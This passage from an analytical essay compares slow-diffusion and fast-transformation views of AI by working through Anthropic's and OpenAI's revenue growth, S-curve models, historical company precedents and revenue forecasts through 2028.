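The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answered the original essay in July 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that institutions making decisions about people, such as courts and hospitals, mostly still used decades-old statistical methods, because mistakes had serious consequences and complicated models were hard to check. The AI Futures Project replied that this evidence came from the most cautious users, but the most aggressive users would determine how fast AI spread. Individual doctors and lawyers were already using AI without waiting for their institutions. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People can consult a chatbot much as they would a junior colleague, so they don't need a lengthy purchasing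 process or training.

The reply also argued from revenue, suggesting that willingness to pay may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users, and that this willingness was growing historically fast.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion". Hundreds of millions of people may have access to a new ability within days, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for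 a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

The two sides' figures for doctors probably differ so much because the surveys asked different questions. The figures also predate nearly all the growth in AI revenue. The two companies' combined run rate roughly quadrupled in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue addresses part of the objection about shallow use, because customers who pay per token pay only for what they use, and subscribers who lose interest can cancel. A fourfold rise in spending is therefore better evidence of deeper use than a fourfold rise in registered users would be, but it doesn't show whether customers have reorganised their work.

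The most important disagreement is about whose adoption matters. The AI Futures Project considers the key users to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company faces little regulation, its staff are skilled at using AI, and it can apply its newest model to its own research immediately. If this speeds up AI progress enough, the resulting systems could help remove the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere.

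Narayanan doubts that faster research inside AI companies would have such sudden effects outside them. His example is medicine, where clinical trials can require thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years, however fast AI research moves. But he and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself, and Narayanan's 2026 defence of their framework applies only until that or a similar break with the past.

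The AI Futures Project's answer on diffusion also makes revenue less useful as evidence for its own view. If AI companies' use of their own models matters most, rapid change could begin before customers spend any more, or fail to begin even if they spend far more. METR's estimate that Anthropic's research has sped up is more relevant to this part of the dispute than Anthropic's sales.

### Why early growth can't reveal the ceiling

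An S-curve starts out almost exponential and slows as it nears a ceiling. In its standard form, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is:

r(1 − R/K)

R is revenue, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when revenue is tiny. The expression in brackets is the share of the ceiling still unfilled. The growth rate is continuous, so an initial pace of 5x a year corresponds to r = ln 5, or about 1.61.

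Suppose a company starts at that pace and has a revenue ceiling of $2 trillion a year. At $81 billion, Anthropic's run rate at the end of October 2026, its revenue is 4% of the ceiling. Its growth rate is 1.61 × 0.96, or 1.54, which is 4.7x a year if the rate holds. The annualized pace is still 3.3x at $500 billion, then falls to 2.2x at $1 trillion and 1.5x at $1.5 trillion. In dollars, revenue grows fastest at half the ceiling, so the company would add more revenue each year than the year before until it reached about $1 trillion.

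The next table applies the formula to four possible ceilings, with r the same throughout and revenue starting at $81 billion.

| Ceiling | Annualized pace at $81 billion | Revenue after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 3.9x | $246 billion | $414 billion | $480 billion |
| $2 trillion | 4.7x | $349 billion | $1.0 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| $10 trillion | 4.9x | $392 billion | $1.7 trillion | $5.1 trillion |
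| None | 5.0x | $405 billion | $2.0 trillion | $10.1 trillion |

A company heading for $2 trillion in revenue and one heading for $10 trillion would be growing at nearly the same pace today. After a year their revenue would differ by about 12%, which is within the 6–17% that reporting revenue gross may add to Anthropic's figures. The difference would become obvious only in the second and third years.

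In practice the problem is worse, because nobody knows r either. Even if Anthropic's r were ln 5, recent data would give very different ceilings. Its pace of 1.7x in August and September 2026 would imply a ceiling of about $100 billion, while its pace of 4.9x in October would imply several trillion.

An AI company could earn $2 trillion a year, about 25 times Anthropic's current revenue, while its customers' staff did much the same jobs somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025) roughly estimates what OpenAI could earn from modest productivity gains. It assumes that work people can do remotely accounts for about 20% of the world's $110 trillion of output, that AI makes this work 10% more productive, and that OpenAI keeps 10% of the gain. The result is $220 billion a year. If AI made the work 30% more productive and OpenAI kept 30% of the gain, the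 same calculation would give $2 trillion. Epoch AI calls its inputs speculative.

The logistic formula doesn't explain why growth slows. The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, offers one explanation. In the model, some people buy a new product independently, and others buy because they see people using it. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, the share who buy per year is (p + qF)(1 − F), where p measures independent buying and q measures imitation. If p is 0.01 and q is 1, for example, sales to new buyers peak after about four and a half years, when about half of the eventual buyers have bought. Growth then slows because fewer buyers remain, even if the product hasn't gotten worse. The model fits AI companies imperfectly because it counts only first purchases, and an AI customer's spending can grow many times over after that.

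### Companies that have grown this fast

Past companies offer another way to judge how long such growth can last. In October 2025 Epoch AI looked for US companies from the previous fifty years that had grown as fast as OpenAI, leaving out growth that came mainly from mergers. It found four that went from less than $1 billion of revenue to more than $10 billion in three years: Google (2002–2005), Uber (2014–2017), the gas company Cheniere Energy (2015–2018) and the vaccine maker Moderna, whose sales jumped in 2021 because of the pandemic. Only Google has since reached $100 billion.

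OpenAI's growth to $10 billion therefore had precedents, but the growth it planned from there was unprecedented. It expected $13 billion of revenue in 2025 and projected growth of 2.3x in 2026, 2x in 2027 and 1.6x in 2028, which would bring annual revenue to about $100 billion. The next table compares that plan with the growth of the companies that Epoch AI found. The annual multiples are averages that assume each company grew exactly tenfold, except for OpenAI's, which comes from its projections.

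| Company | Time from about $10 billion to $100 billion | Average annual multiple |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (plan) | 3 years | 1.9x |
| ByteDance | 5 years | 1.6x |
| Tesla, Meta | 7 years | 1.4x |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 years | 1.3x |
| Walmart | 9 years | 1.3x |
| Google | 10 years | 1.3x |

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was the only outstanding example from outside the United States. Nvidia grew faster than its average in two years near the end of the period, slightly more than doubling its revenue each year from a starting point of about $28 billion. Epoch AI found only two other companies that had doubled their revenue in a year from above $10 billion. The drug maker Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 because of a hepatitis C treatment, and Cheniere went from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices rose. Revenue at both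 companies levelled off and fell within two years.

The search was not exhaustive. It did not use a complete database of company revenue and relied heavily on AI models for examples, with some checks by hand. Nvidia is also a questionable precedent for AI companies, because much of its recent growth came from selling chips to them.

Growth usually slows as a company gets larger. A company with $1 billion of revenue needs $2 billion of new sales to triple, while one with $100 billion needs $200 billion, which is more than most large companies' revenue. The keenest customers also tend to buy first, and later ones take more persuading. You and Bye add that companies use up the easiest technical improvements and that their products mature. They describe a natural path in which revenue triples each year, then doubles, then grows by 50%, and finally grows at the pace of today's technology giants.

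On this evidence, Epoch AI thought OpenAI would probably miss its target. But so far OpenAI is ahead of its plan, which called for about $30 billion of revenue in 2026. According to press reports, it took in $22.4 billion in the first nine months, and a final quarter at its recent annualized run rate of $50 billion would bring the year to about $35 billion. Epoch AI had also considered a case in which OpenAI "merely" took in $50 billion in 2028, a level its run rate reached in 2026.

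Anthropic departed even further from the historical pattern. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about seven times its revenue in all of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) compares Anthropic with Snowflake, a data-storage company that was a model of fast growth in business software even though it took a decade to reach $1 billion. Zoom, the video-calling company, roughly quadrupled its revenue during the pandemic, but from a much smaller base than Anthropic's.

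The acceleration in revenue growth is harder to explain under the slow-diffusion view than its size. In both the logistic and Bass models, the annualized growth rate always falls as revenue rises. But the two companies' combined growth sped up in 2025 and again in early 2026, so no single S-curve with a fixed ceiling fits it.

Supporters of slow diffusion can answer that coding agents opened a new market late in 2025, which started a new S-curve on top of the old one. You and Bye consider this possibility and compare it with the launch of ChatGPT, which also brought a burst of growth and then a slowdown. The slower growth since July 2026 fits this explanation well. But supporters who can add another S-curve after each surge haven't predicted much unless they say beforehand which abilities will start one and how much revenue it will bring.

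### The objection to extrapolation

A broader criticism is that forecasters need some account of what caused a revenue trend before assuming it will continue. If a restaurant chain with $4 billion in annual sales kept growing 15% a year, its sales would exceed today's world output in 73 years. Nobody forecasts this, because everyone understands roughly why restaurant chains stop growing. Anthropic's run rate rose about 900-fold between the end of 2023 and October 2026. Another 900-fold rise over the next 34 months would take it above $70 trillion, or about two-thirds of world output, by the summer of 2029.

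Critics therefore say that an AI company's revenue chart can't show whether the company will build an AI that does most jobs, because a good but limited product could have produced the same chart so far. Professional investors have seen the figures too, and they don't price shares by assuming that the last three years of growth will repeat. Lifland's complaint that the same method gives different dates for OpenAI and Nvidia is an example of this problem.

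The criticism is strongest against forecasts that use only a chart, such as Larsen's argument in its shortest form. It is weaker against the AI Futures Project, which proposes a cause. In its model, compute and research improve AI, and better AI earns more. Someone who disagrees has to show that one of those links is weak, because the forecast does more than extend a trend line.

A trend can be useful even when its cause is unclear. OpenAI's revenue stayed close to the fitted trend for 13 months after the period that Epoch AI studied, and during that time the trend was a better predictor than the history of other large companies. Then OpenAI's run rate stopped rising in the autumn, which nothing in the trend had indicated.

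Supporters of slow diffusion need a causal account too. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in detail why organisations adapt slowly, but not how much customers will spend before they adapt. When supporters of the fast-transformation view asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. That is a real prediction about daily life and work, but it would be compatible with AI revenue of either $100 billion or $1 trillion. Without an explanation of what limits revenue and a rough estimate of that limit, an S-curve predicts that growth will slow but not when.

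## What each view predicts for revenue through 2028

Few people on either side have published a revenue figure for 2028, but an annual multiple is enough to calculate one. NDTV Profit gives Anthropic's run rate as $81 billion at the end of October 2026. The end of 2028 is 26 months later, so if revenue grows by a constant multiple m each year, the run rate will then be:

$81 billion × m^(26/12)

If revenue triples each year, for example, it rises 10.8-fold, to about $880 billion. The next table repeats the calculation for six annual multiples. It also shows the revenue Anthropic would book in all of 2028, because companies and analysts usually forecast a full year's revenue rather than a run rate.

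| Annual multiple | Anthropic's run rate, end of 2027 | Anthropic's run rate, end of 2028 | Anthropic's revenue in 2028 | Both companies' run rate, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | $130 billion | $195 billion | $160 billion | $315 billion |
| 2x | $180 billion | $360 billion | $260 billion | $590 billion |
| 3x | $290 billion | $880 billion | $530 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| 5x | $530 billion | $2.6 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.3 trillion |
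| 7x | $780 billion | $5.5 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $8.9 trillion |
| 10x | $1.2 trillion | $11.9 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $19.2 trillion |

The last column assumes that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of October, because Hindustan Times reports about that amount for both the end of September and the end of November. Counting OpenAI's partner sales gross might raise the combined starting point from $131 billion to about $150 billion. Every figure in the column would then be 15% higher, which is small compared with the gaps between rows.

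Anthropic's prospectus estimates that knowledge workers created about $40 trillion of value in 2025, a third of the world economy, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). If the two companies' revenue grew 1.5x a year, it would equal less than 1% of that value at the end of 2028. At 3x a year it would equal about 3.5%, and at 10x nearly half.

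### Multiples implied by the fast-transformation view

The AI Futures Project comes closest to stating a multiple. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues said the leading company's revenue was growing 5–7x a year. They were describing growth at the time, not forecasting 2028, but if it lasted until then, Anthropic's run rate would be between $2.6 trillion and $5.5 trillion.

Extending the trend in AI capability gives a higher figure. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first models that reason at length before answering came out in September 2024. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in that score. If both trends continued, revenue would grow 8.6x a year and reach $8.5 trillion.

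Computing capacity seems unlikely to grow fast enough to support that much revenue. The brokerage New Street Research expects Anthropic's capacity to grow from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to CNA's *New Street starts Anthropic coverage with 'buy' rating* (2026). New Street estimates that Anthropic has already contracted for 17 of those 30 gigawatts. At a constant annual growth rate, capacity would be about 12 gigawatts at the end of 2028.

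Anthropic is on course to end 2026 with a run rate near $94 billion, or about $19 billion per gigawatt. If that ratio held, 12 gigawatts would bring in about $230 billion a year. Anthropic would have to earn nearly four times as much per gigawatt by the end of 2028 to triple its revenue each year, and 24 times as much to grow it sevenfold each year.

Some of that increase is plausible. Newer chips do more work with the same power, and an AI that can replace an engineer could sell for much more than one that only helps engineers. Without any increase, Kokotajlo's estimate that Anthropic's compute would triple in 2027 implies revenue would triple too. That makes 3x a reasonable low estimate for someone who holds the fast-transformation view, though nobody at the AI Futures Project has proposed it as a forecast.

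AI might transform the economy without earning trillions in revenue. Suppose that by the end of 2028 AI does a tenth of the world's knowledge work, and competition limits AI companies to a quarter of that work's value. The industry would then earn $1 trillion a year. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic took all of it, their combined revenue would have grown only about 2.6x a year.

Elon Musk's forecast is much higher. According to The Motley Fool's *Here's What a $10,000 Investment in Anthropic Could Be Worth by 2030* (2026), he believes SpaceX, which owns xAI, will have $500 billion to $1 trillion of recurring revenue by the end of 2027. Anthropic, which sells far more AI, would have to grow between 4.8x and 8.6x a year to reach that range by then. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so some of the revenue Musk expects could come from those businesses.

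### Multiples implied by the slow-diffusion view

Supporters of the slow-diffusion view don't appear to have stated a growth multiple, so one has to be inferred from the evidence they use. The lowest estimate comes from the history of other large companies. Epoch AI found seven US companies that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion of revenue in ten years or less, and their median growth rate was 1.3x a year. At that rate, Anthropic would reach about $140 billion at the end of 2028.

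A gradual slowdown from today's pace gives about twice as much. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at 2.4x a year until the end of 2026, doubles in 2027 and grows 50% in 2028, it will reach about $280 billion.

Revenue could be higher still if it follows an S-curve. Starting from $81 billion and initially growing 5x a year, as in the earlier example, it would reach $430 billion by the end of 2028 with a ceiling of $500 billion, and about $1.2 trillion with a ceiling of $2 trillion. Since AI companies might earn $2 trillion from modest productivity gains, a supporter of slow diffusion could accept even the $1.2 trillion figure. However, 5x a year is a generous initial rate, given how much Anthropic's growth has slowed since July.

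| View and basis | Average annual multiple | Stated or inferred | Anthropic's run rate, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion: history of large companies | 1.3x | inferred | $140 billion |
| Slow diffusion: gradual slowdown | 1.8x | inferred | $280 billion |
| Slow diffusion: S-curve with $500 billion ceiling | 2.2x | inferred | $430 billion |
| Slow diffusion: S-curve with $2 trillion ceiling | 3.4x | inferred | $1.2 trillion |
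| Fast transformation: revenue grows with compute | 3x | inferred | $880 billion |
| Fast transformation: AI Futures Project's growth rate | 5–7x | stated for August 2026, extended here | $2.6–5.5 trillion |
| Fast transformation: capability trend | 8.6x | inferred | $8.5 trillion |

The two ranges overlap at growth of about 3x a year, which would bring Anthropic's run rate to roughly $1 trillion at the end of 2028. If AI companies can collect only a small part of the value they create, as in the $1 trillion example, the overlap extends down to about 2.5x. A run rate between $600 billion and $1.2 trillion would therefore do little to show which view is right.

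A reviewer on Second Thoughts made a broader version of this point, arguing that the two sides' predictions hardly diverge until AI can do nearly everything people can. Lifland disagreed. He expects plenty of evidence before then, though he worries that none of it will be obviously decisive, so people won't change their minds.

Very high revenue could be decisive evidence that AI is transforming the economy quickly. A run rate above $2.6 trillion would mean one company was collecting more than 6% of the value of all knowledge work, five years after its annual revenue was $41 million. That would be very hard to explain unless AI were doing a great deal of the work.

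Low revenue would be less of a problem for the fast-transformation view. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so its members could blame weak sales on a government pause or on companies holding back their best models. Revenue that stayed below $200 billion would be harder for them to explain if companies released their best models and kept adding compute.

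Revenue at the end of 2027 will already provide useful evidence. Anthropic's run rate would then be about $180 billion if it grew 2x a year and $530 billion if it grew 5x, a gap far too large for accounting differences to explain.

### What the companies and analysts expect

Both companies have projected growth near the bottom of the range. *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic expected $190–200 billion of revenue in 2028. Reaching that from October's run rate would take growth of about 1.7x a year. If Anthropic kept growing at its pace since July, its run rate would pass $195 billion in the autumn of 2027.

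Anthropic's revenue forecast is surprisingly low given what it has said about AI. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as AI that could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that can be done remotely, though there might not be enough compute to automate them all at once. It gives the prediction only about a 6% chance of coming true. If Anthropic did build such a system on schedule, the forecast $195 billion would be only 0.5% of the value of the world's knowledge work in the following year.

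The two forecasts could still be compatible. Compute might limit sales, or competition might force prices down. The revenue forecast may also be deliberately cautious, because bankers were using it to price Anthropic's shares. In *Anthropic IPO估值有多激进？*, a Chinese account of the same Reuters report, 李 calls it unusual to base a valuation directly on revenue two years ahead. A company's share price would probably fall if it missed such a forecast soon after listing, so it has a good reason to forecast less revenue than it hopes for.

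OpenAI's 2025 projection of $100 billion for 2028 now looks modest too. The company had a run rate of $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and needs to grow about 1.5x a year to meet the projection. It expected about half of the $100 billion to come directly from ChatGPT. Epoch AI calculated that this was equivalent to 210 million subscriptions at the price of the standard Plus plan. In April 2025, OpenAI had 20 million paid subscriptions of all kinds. It has since started selling advertising in ChatGPT, and Hindustan Times reports that the ads were bringing in $3 billion a year by late 2026.

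Outside forecasts for Anthropic vary more. Morningstar expects nearly $360 billion by 2031, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The next table compares this forecast with the others. It uses New Street's 2026 estimate of $53 billion as the starting point for all of them except The Motley Fool's, which starts from $50.5 billion.

| Forecast for Anthropic | Revenue | Average annual multiple from 2026 |
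|---|---|---|
| Morningstar | nearly $360 billion in 2031 | 1.5x |
| New Street | $505 billion in 2030 | 1.8x |
| Anthropic, as reported | $190–200 billion in 2028 | 1.9x |
| The Motley Fool | $505 billion in 2028 | 3.2x |

These multiples compare whole years, and Anthropic's growth during 2026 has already produced part of the rise, so its own forecast is 1.9x here but only 1.7x from October's run rate. If New Street's forecast grew by the same percentage every year, it would imply about $165 billion in 2028. New Street's actual figure for that year is probably higher, because analysts usually expect growth to slow over time. The Motley Fool's path, which it calls speculative, is a list of assumed growth rates, starting with 300% in 2027 and 150% in 2028.

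Morningstar's analysts are optimistic for reasons close to the slow-diffusion account. They think Anthropic can keep growing because businesses are still early in adopting AI. They also warn that cheaper models may become good enough for many customers and limit what Anthropic can charge.

The share price also indicates what investors expect. El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) calculates that Anthropic would need annual revenue of $140 billion to support a valuation of $1.4 trillion if investors pay ten times revenue, $175 billion at eight times and $280 billion at five times. If Anthropic's run rate grows 1.5x a year, it will pass the first two figures by the end of 2028 but fall well short of the third. At 2x a year, it will pass all three by then.

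The same arithmetic suggests that investors think the fast-transformation view's larger revenue figures are unlikely. A company with $5.5 trillion of revenue would be worth about $27 trillion at five times revenue. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing price of $83 a share, and about $2.2 trillion after the shares rose 45%. Even if investors thought Anthropic would be worthless in every other case, the $2.2 trillion valuation would imply at most about an 8% chance of $5.5 trillion in revenue. The true limit could be somewhat higher, because investors discount distant and risky gains and may expect governments or competitors to take much of the profit.

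### How earlier forecasts turned out

Revenue forecasts made in 2025 were mostly too low, and those for Anthropic were far too low.

| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's run rate in 2026 (*AI 2027*) | April 2025 | $55 billion | $81 billion at the end of October |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2026 (its own) | 2025 | about $30 billion | on course for about $35 billion |
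| Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2026 (its own) | October 2025 | $20–26 billion | $81 billion at the end of October |
| Anthropic overtakes OpenAI (Epoch AI) | early 2026 | by mid-2026 if trends held | spring 2026 |
| OpenAI's run rate in late 2026 (its own) | 2026 | about $60 billion | $50 billion at the end of November |

The biggest mistake was Anthropic's forecast of its own revenue. Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report, gives Anthropic's base case for the end of 2026 as $20 billion and its best case as $26 billion. The company had recently been growing much faster than either target implied, and it had better data than any outsider. It passed the best case by about the start of April.

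Simply extending the trend worked better. In early 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that Anthropic's revenue had grown 10x a year since reaching $1 billion, compared with 3.4x for OpenAI, and that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by mid-2026. Epoch AI called this extrapolation aggressive. Anthropic's growth had already slowed to 7x a year since July 2025, and both companies reportedly expected to grow more slowly than their trends. One reader replied that Anthropic would probably grow 3–5x in 2026 and would be lucky to catch up by December.

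OpenAI's annualized revenue was $25 billion at the end of February, according to The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* (2026), and Anthropic's had passed $30 billion by about 1 April. Anthropic counts partner sales gross, so the two may still have been nearly level then on a comparable basis. By the second quarter, Anthropic's lead in booked revenue was larger than its partner fees could explain. It's less clear that Anthropic would be ahead if OpenAI also counted all its partner sales gross.

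*AI 2027*, a forecast by supporters of fast transformation, predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion of annualized revenue in 2026. It extended OpenAI's growth from about $1 billion in 2023 to about $4 billion in 2024, assuming growth would gradually slow. Critics noted that this trend was based on two data points from a single company.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it had predicted. AI companies' revenue and valuation received a combined grade of 80%. Lifland explained on Second Thoughts that this was an average of two grades and that valuation had scored only 44%, so revenue must have scored about 116%, ahead of the scenario. Many readers had taken the 80% to mean that revenue was behind. By spring revenue was further ahead, and valuations had roughly caught up. The leading company's run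 rate passed $55 billion between May and the end of July.

Revenue exceeded the *AI 2027* forecast, while AI capabilities fell behind it. In August Lifland and colleagues estimated that events overall were moving at 70–90% of the predicted pace. Customers were therefore paying more for AI of a given ability than the scenario had assumed. This makes the revenue figures weaker support for *AI 2027* than they first appear, because the scenario predicted that revenue and capability would rise together. Revenue might also be higher than predicted when an automated coder arrives.

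In the exchange on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo thought the revenue mattered because it was "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". The reviewer agreed that about $60 billion a year was extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought it was low given how well the models did on benchmarks. On that reading, the gap between benchmark results and revenue was a sign of the difficulties in using AI that the slow-diffusion view predicts.

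In another forecast connected with *AI 2027*, the forecasting company FutureSearch worked out how the scenario's fictional leading company could reach $100 billion a year in revenue by mid-2027. At its pace since July, Anthropic would pass that level around the end of January 2027, and it needs to grow only 1.4x a year to pass it by midyear. OpenAI, whose early revenue was the basis for the forecast's trend, would have to double its run rate in seven months. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project also invited readers to predict that year's AI revenue, benchmark scores and public opinion, and it can score their answers once the year-end figures are available.

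The low forecasts were low largely because hardly anyone foresaw how much businesses would spend on coding agents in early 2026. Since they share that cause, they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A forecaster who responded to the surge by expecting faster growth everywhere would have been wrong about OpenAI, whose run rate stalled in the autumn. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) considers whether Anthropic's slower third quarter was a temporary slowdown, with exponential growth resuming over the coming year, or a sign that demand for its coding tool and other products is close to saturation.

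Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have published a revenue forecast, so the slow-diffusion view can't be graded in the same way. But a forecast based on the history of large companies would have been far too low. At the median rate of 1.3x, Anthropic's run rate would have risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $12 billion a year later, less than a sixth of its actual level by October. OpenAI's would have risen from $21.4 billion to $28 billion, a little over half the actual figure.

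## Whether growth comes from better models or wider adoption

Spending on coding agents surged past most 2025 forecasts, either because models may have become able to do new work or because customers may have caught up with abilities that models already had. If a product never improves, its sales stop growing once everyone who wants it has bought it and uses it as much as they want. Growth from better models can continue for as long as the models improve and there is more work for them to take on. The case for fast transformation therefore depends on better models accounting for much of the growth.

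You and Bye also distinguish model progress from diffusion. They think both have contributed a great deal since 2022, and that diffusion slows significantly after a few years. Even so, they expect revenue would keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow. If the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and capabilities then froze, they think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. They don't show a calculation for this, but it would mean that adoption alone could more than triple revenue.

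### Successive S-curves

OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, when its main product was GPT-3, which few people outside the software industry used. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised its revenue to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, far more than a tenfold increase, and growth slowed to about 3x in 2024. In You and Bye's comparison, coding agents started a similar curve around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Long-run growth would then be a stack of S-curves, each starting when models become good enough for another major use.

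When growth comes from a series of new uses, the average rate depends on how much each use raises revenue and how often a new one appears. If each eventually multiplied revenue by ten, revenue would grow an average of 3.2x a year with a new use every two years, or 2.2x with one every three years, which is roughly the gap between ChatGPT and Opus 4.5. But two cases are too few to show how often new uses appear, and people identified both after the revenue had arrived.

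The next threshold would have to bring in much more money than the last. The two companies' combined run rate was about $131 billion at the end of October 2026. Tripling it in a year would mean adding about $260 billion, compared with the roughly $100 billion they added in the first ten months of 2026. You and Bye mention two possible thresholds, agents that can undertake large projects and agents that automate office work well beyond coding.

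An agent that worked on a project for weeks would use far more tokens than one that fixed a single bug, and customers could compare its price with a team's wages. It would also have more chances to make a mistake that spoiled the later work. Many more people do office work other than coding, but their results are often harder to check. A programmer can run tests on new code, while an expert usually has to read a contract or a marketing plan.

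Anthropic already sells products for law, finance and other office work, though it doesn't publish their revenue. According to Financial Express, more than half of Anthropic's large customers used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from around 30% in the last quarter of 2025. But those applications probably include Claude Code, its coding agent, so the increase could still come mostly from programming.

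Selling these products can also cost Anthropic existing revenue. The research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic* gives the example of Spellbook, which sells contract-review software built on AI models. Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal.

### More customers and more spending per customer

Anthropic counted more than 950 customers that had each generated at least $100,000 of revenue in the twelve months to September 2025, and more than 11,900 a year later, an increase of about 12.5x. Revenue over the same twelve-month periods rose about 13x, which suggests that spending per large customer hardly changed and that new customers brought in nearly all the growth.

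The $100,000 cutoff makes this misleading. Suppose a company has one customer that spends $1 million a year and ten that spend $50,000 each. The next year, all of them spend nine times as much and nobody new signs up. The number of large customers rises from one to eleven, and their average spending rises only from $1 million to about $1.2 million. A count of large customers would make this look like wider adoption, even though all the growth came from existing customers.

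Something similar happened at Anthropic, where customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much by September 2026, even after accounting for those who left or cut back, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If that ratio applies to the roughly $2.7 billion of revenue in the earlier twelve months, those customers paid about $24 billion of the $35 billion in the later twelve months. They would then account for about two-thirds of the increase, and new customers for a third.

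Sacra reports that the large customers provided $26.1 billion, or 74%, of revenue over the latest twelve months, an average of $2.2 million each. Without the same percentage for the year before, outsiders can't calculate how much that average has changed.

Even a perfect split of revenue growth between old and new customers wouldn't separate progress from adoption. A company may sign up because a new model can do a job that earlier ones couldn't, so some revenue from new customers comes from progress. An existing customer may spend more because it has given the same tool to 50 teams instead of one, which is adoption inside the company. Telling these apart would require figures on how many people at each customer use Claude, for what, and with which model, which the filing's customer counts don't provide.

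Anthropic has more room to add large customers worldwide than in the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Financial Express (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 already pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, as do more than 30% of the Global 2000, a worldwide list. The number of Fortune 500 companies paying that much therefore cannot double, and further growth from this group will have to come mostly from higher spending by each company.

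Some of Anthropic's largest customers may already be near the limit of what they will spend. Its five largest provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but only 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. If their share was also 29% in the second quarter, their spending hardly rose in the third, while everyone else's rose by about 60%. A likely reason, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), is that Meta and Microsoft, which had been spending billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, have more recently been pushing their staff to use tools developed in-house. Many companies also began limiting their engineers' AI spending after a short-lived craze for "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. Part of the surge in early 2026 may therefore have been a fad that had little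 to do with better models or lasting adoption.

### How much revenue comes from coding

If coding agents caused the jump in 2026, coding should account for much of the new revenue. The best available figures are for Claude Code alone, and they stop in February 2026, before most of the jump.

| Date | Claude Code run rate | Anthropic run rate | Claude Code's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | over $0.5 billion | over $5 billion | about 10% |
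| February 2026 | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion | about 18% |

Claude Code's revenue run rate grew about fivefold in six months, while the run rate for the rest of Anthropic's business grew 2.6x. But Claude Code provided only $2 billion of the $9 billion total increase. The 2025 figures come from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Valued at $183 Billion Amid ‘Exponential Growth in Demand’*, which quotes a company press release. The later figures come from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* and an Anthropic funding announcement.

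Coding's true share is higher, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' products. The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) notes that Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Claude Code, also runs on Anthropic's models. Cursor's annualized revenue rose tenfold to $500 million between November 2024 and June 2025, and some of that money went to Anthropic. Other businesses build private coding tools on Anthropic's models. Coding could easily have provided more than half of Anthropic's revenue by the summer of 2026, but no published figure confirms this.

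The split between usage and subscription revenue does little to show whether growth comes from better models or wider adoption. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 revenue included $3.8 billion from usage, which customers pay for by the token, and $789 million from subscriptions. Usage therefore made up about 83%. That share fell slightly, to 79%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. A coding boom might be expected to raise it, because an agent makes many model calls while it reads files, edits them and runs tests. But subscribers can use Claude Code too, so some of the coding boom is in the subscription figure.

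### Few firms use AI, but some spend heavily

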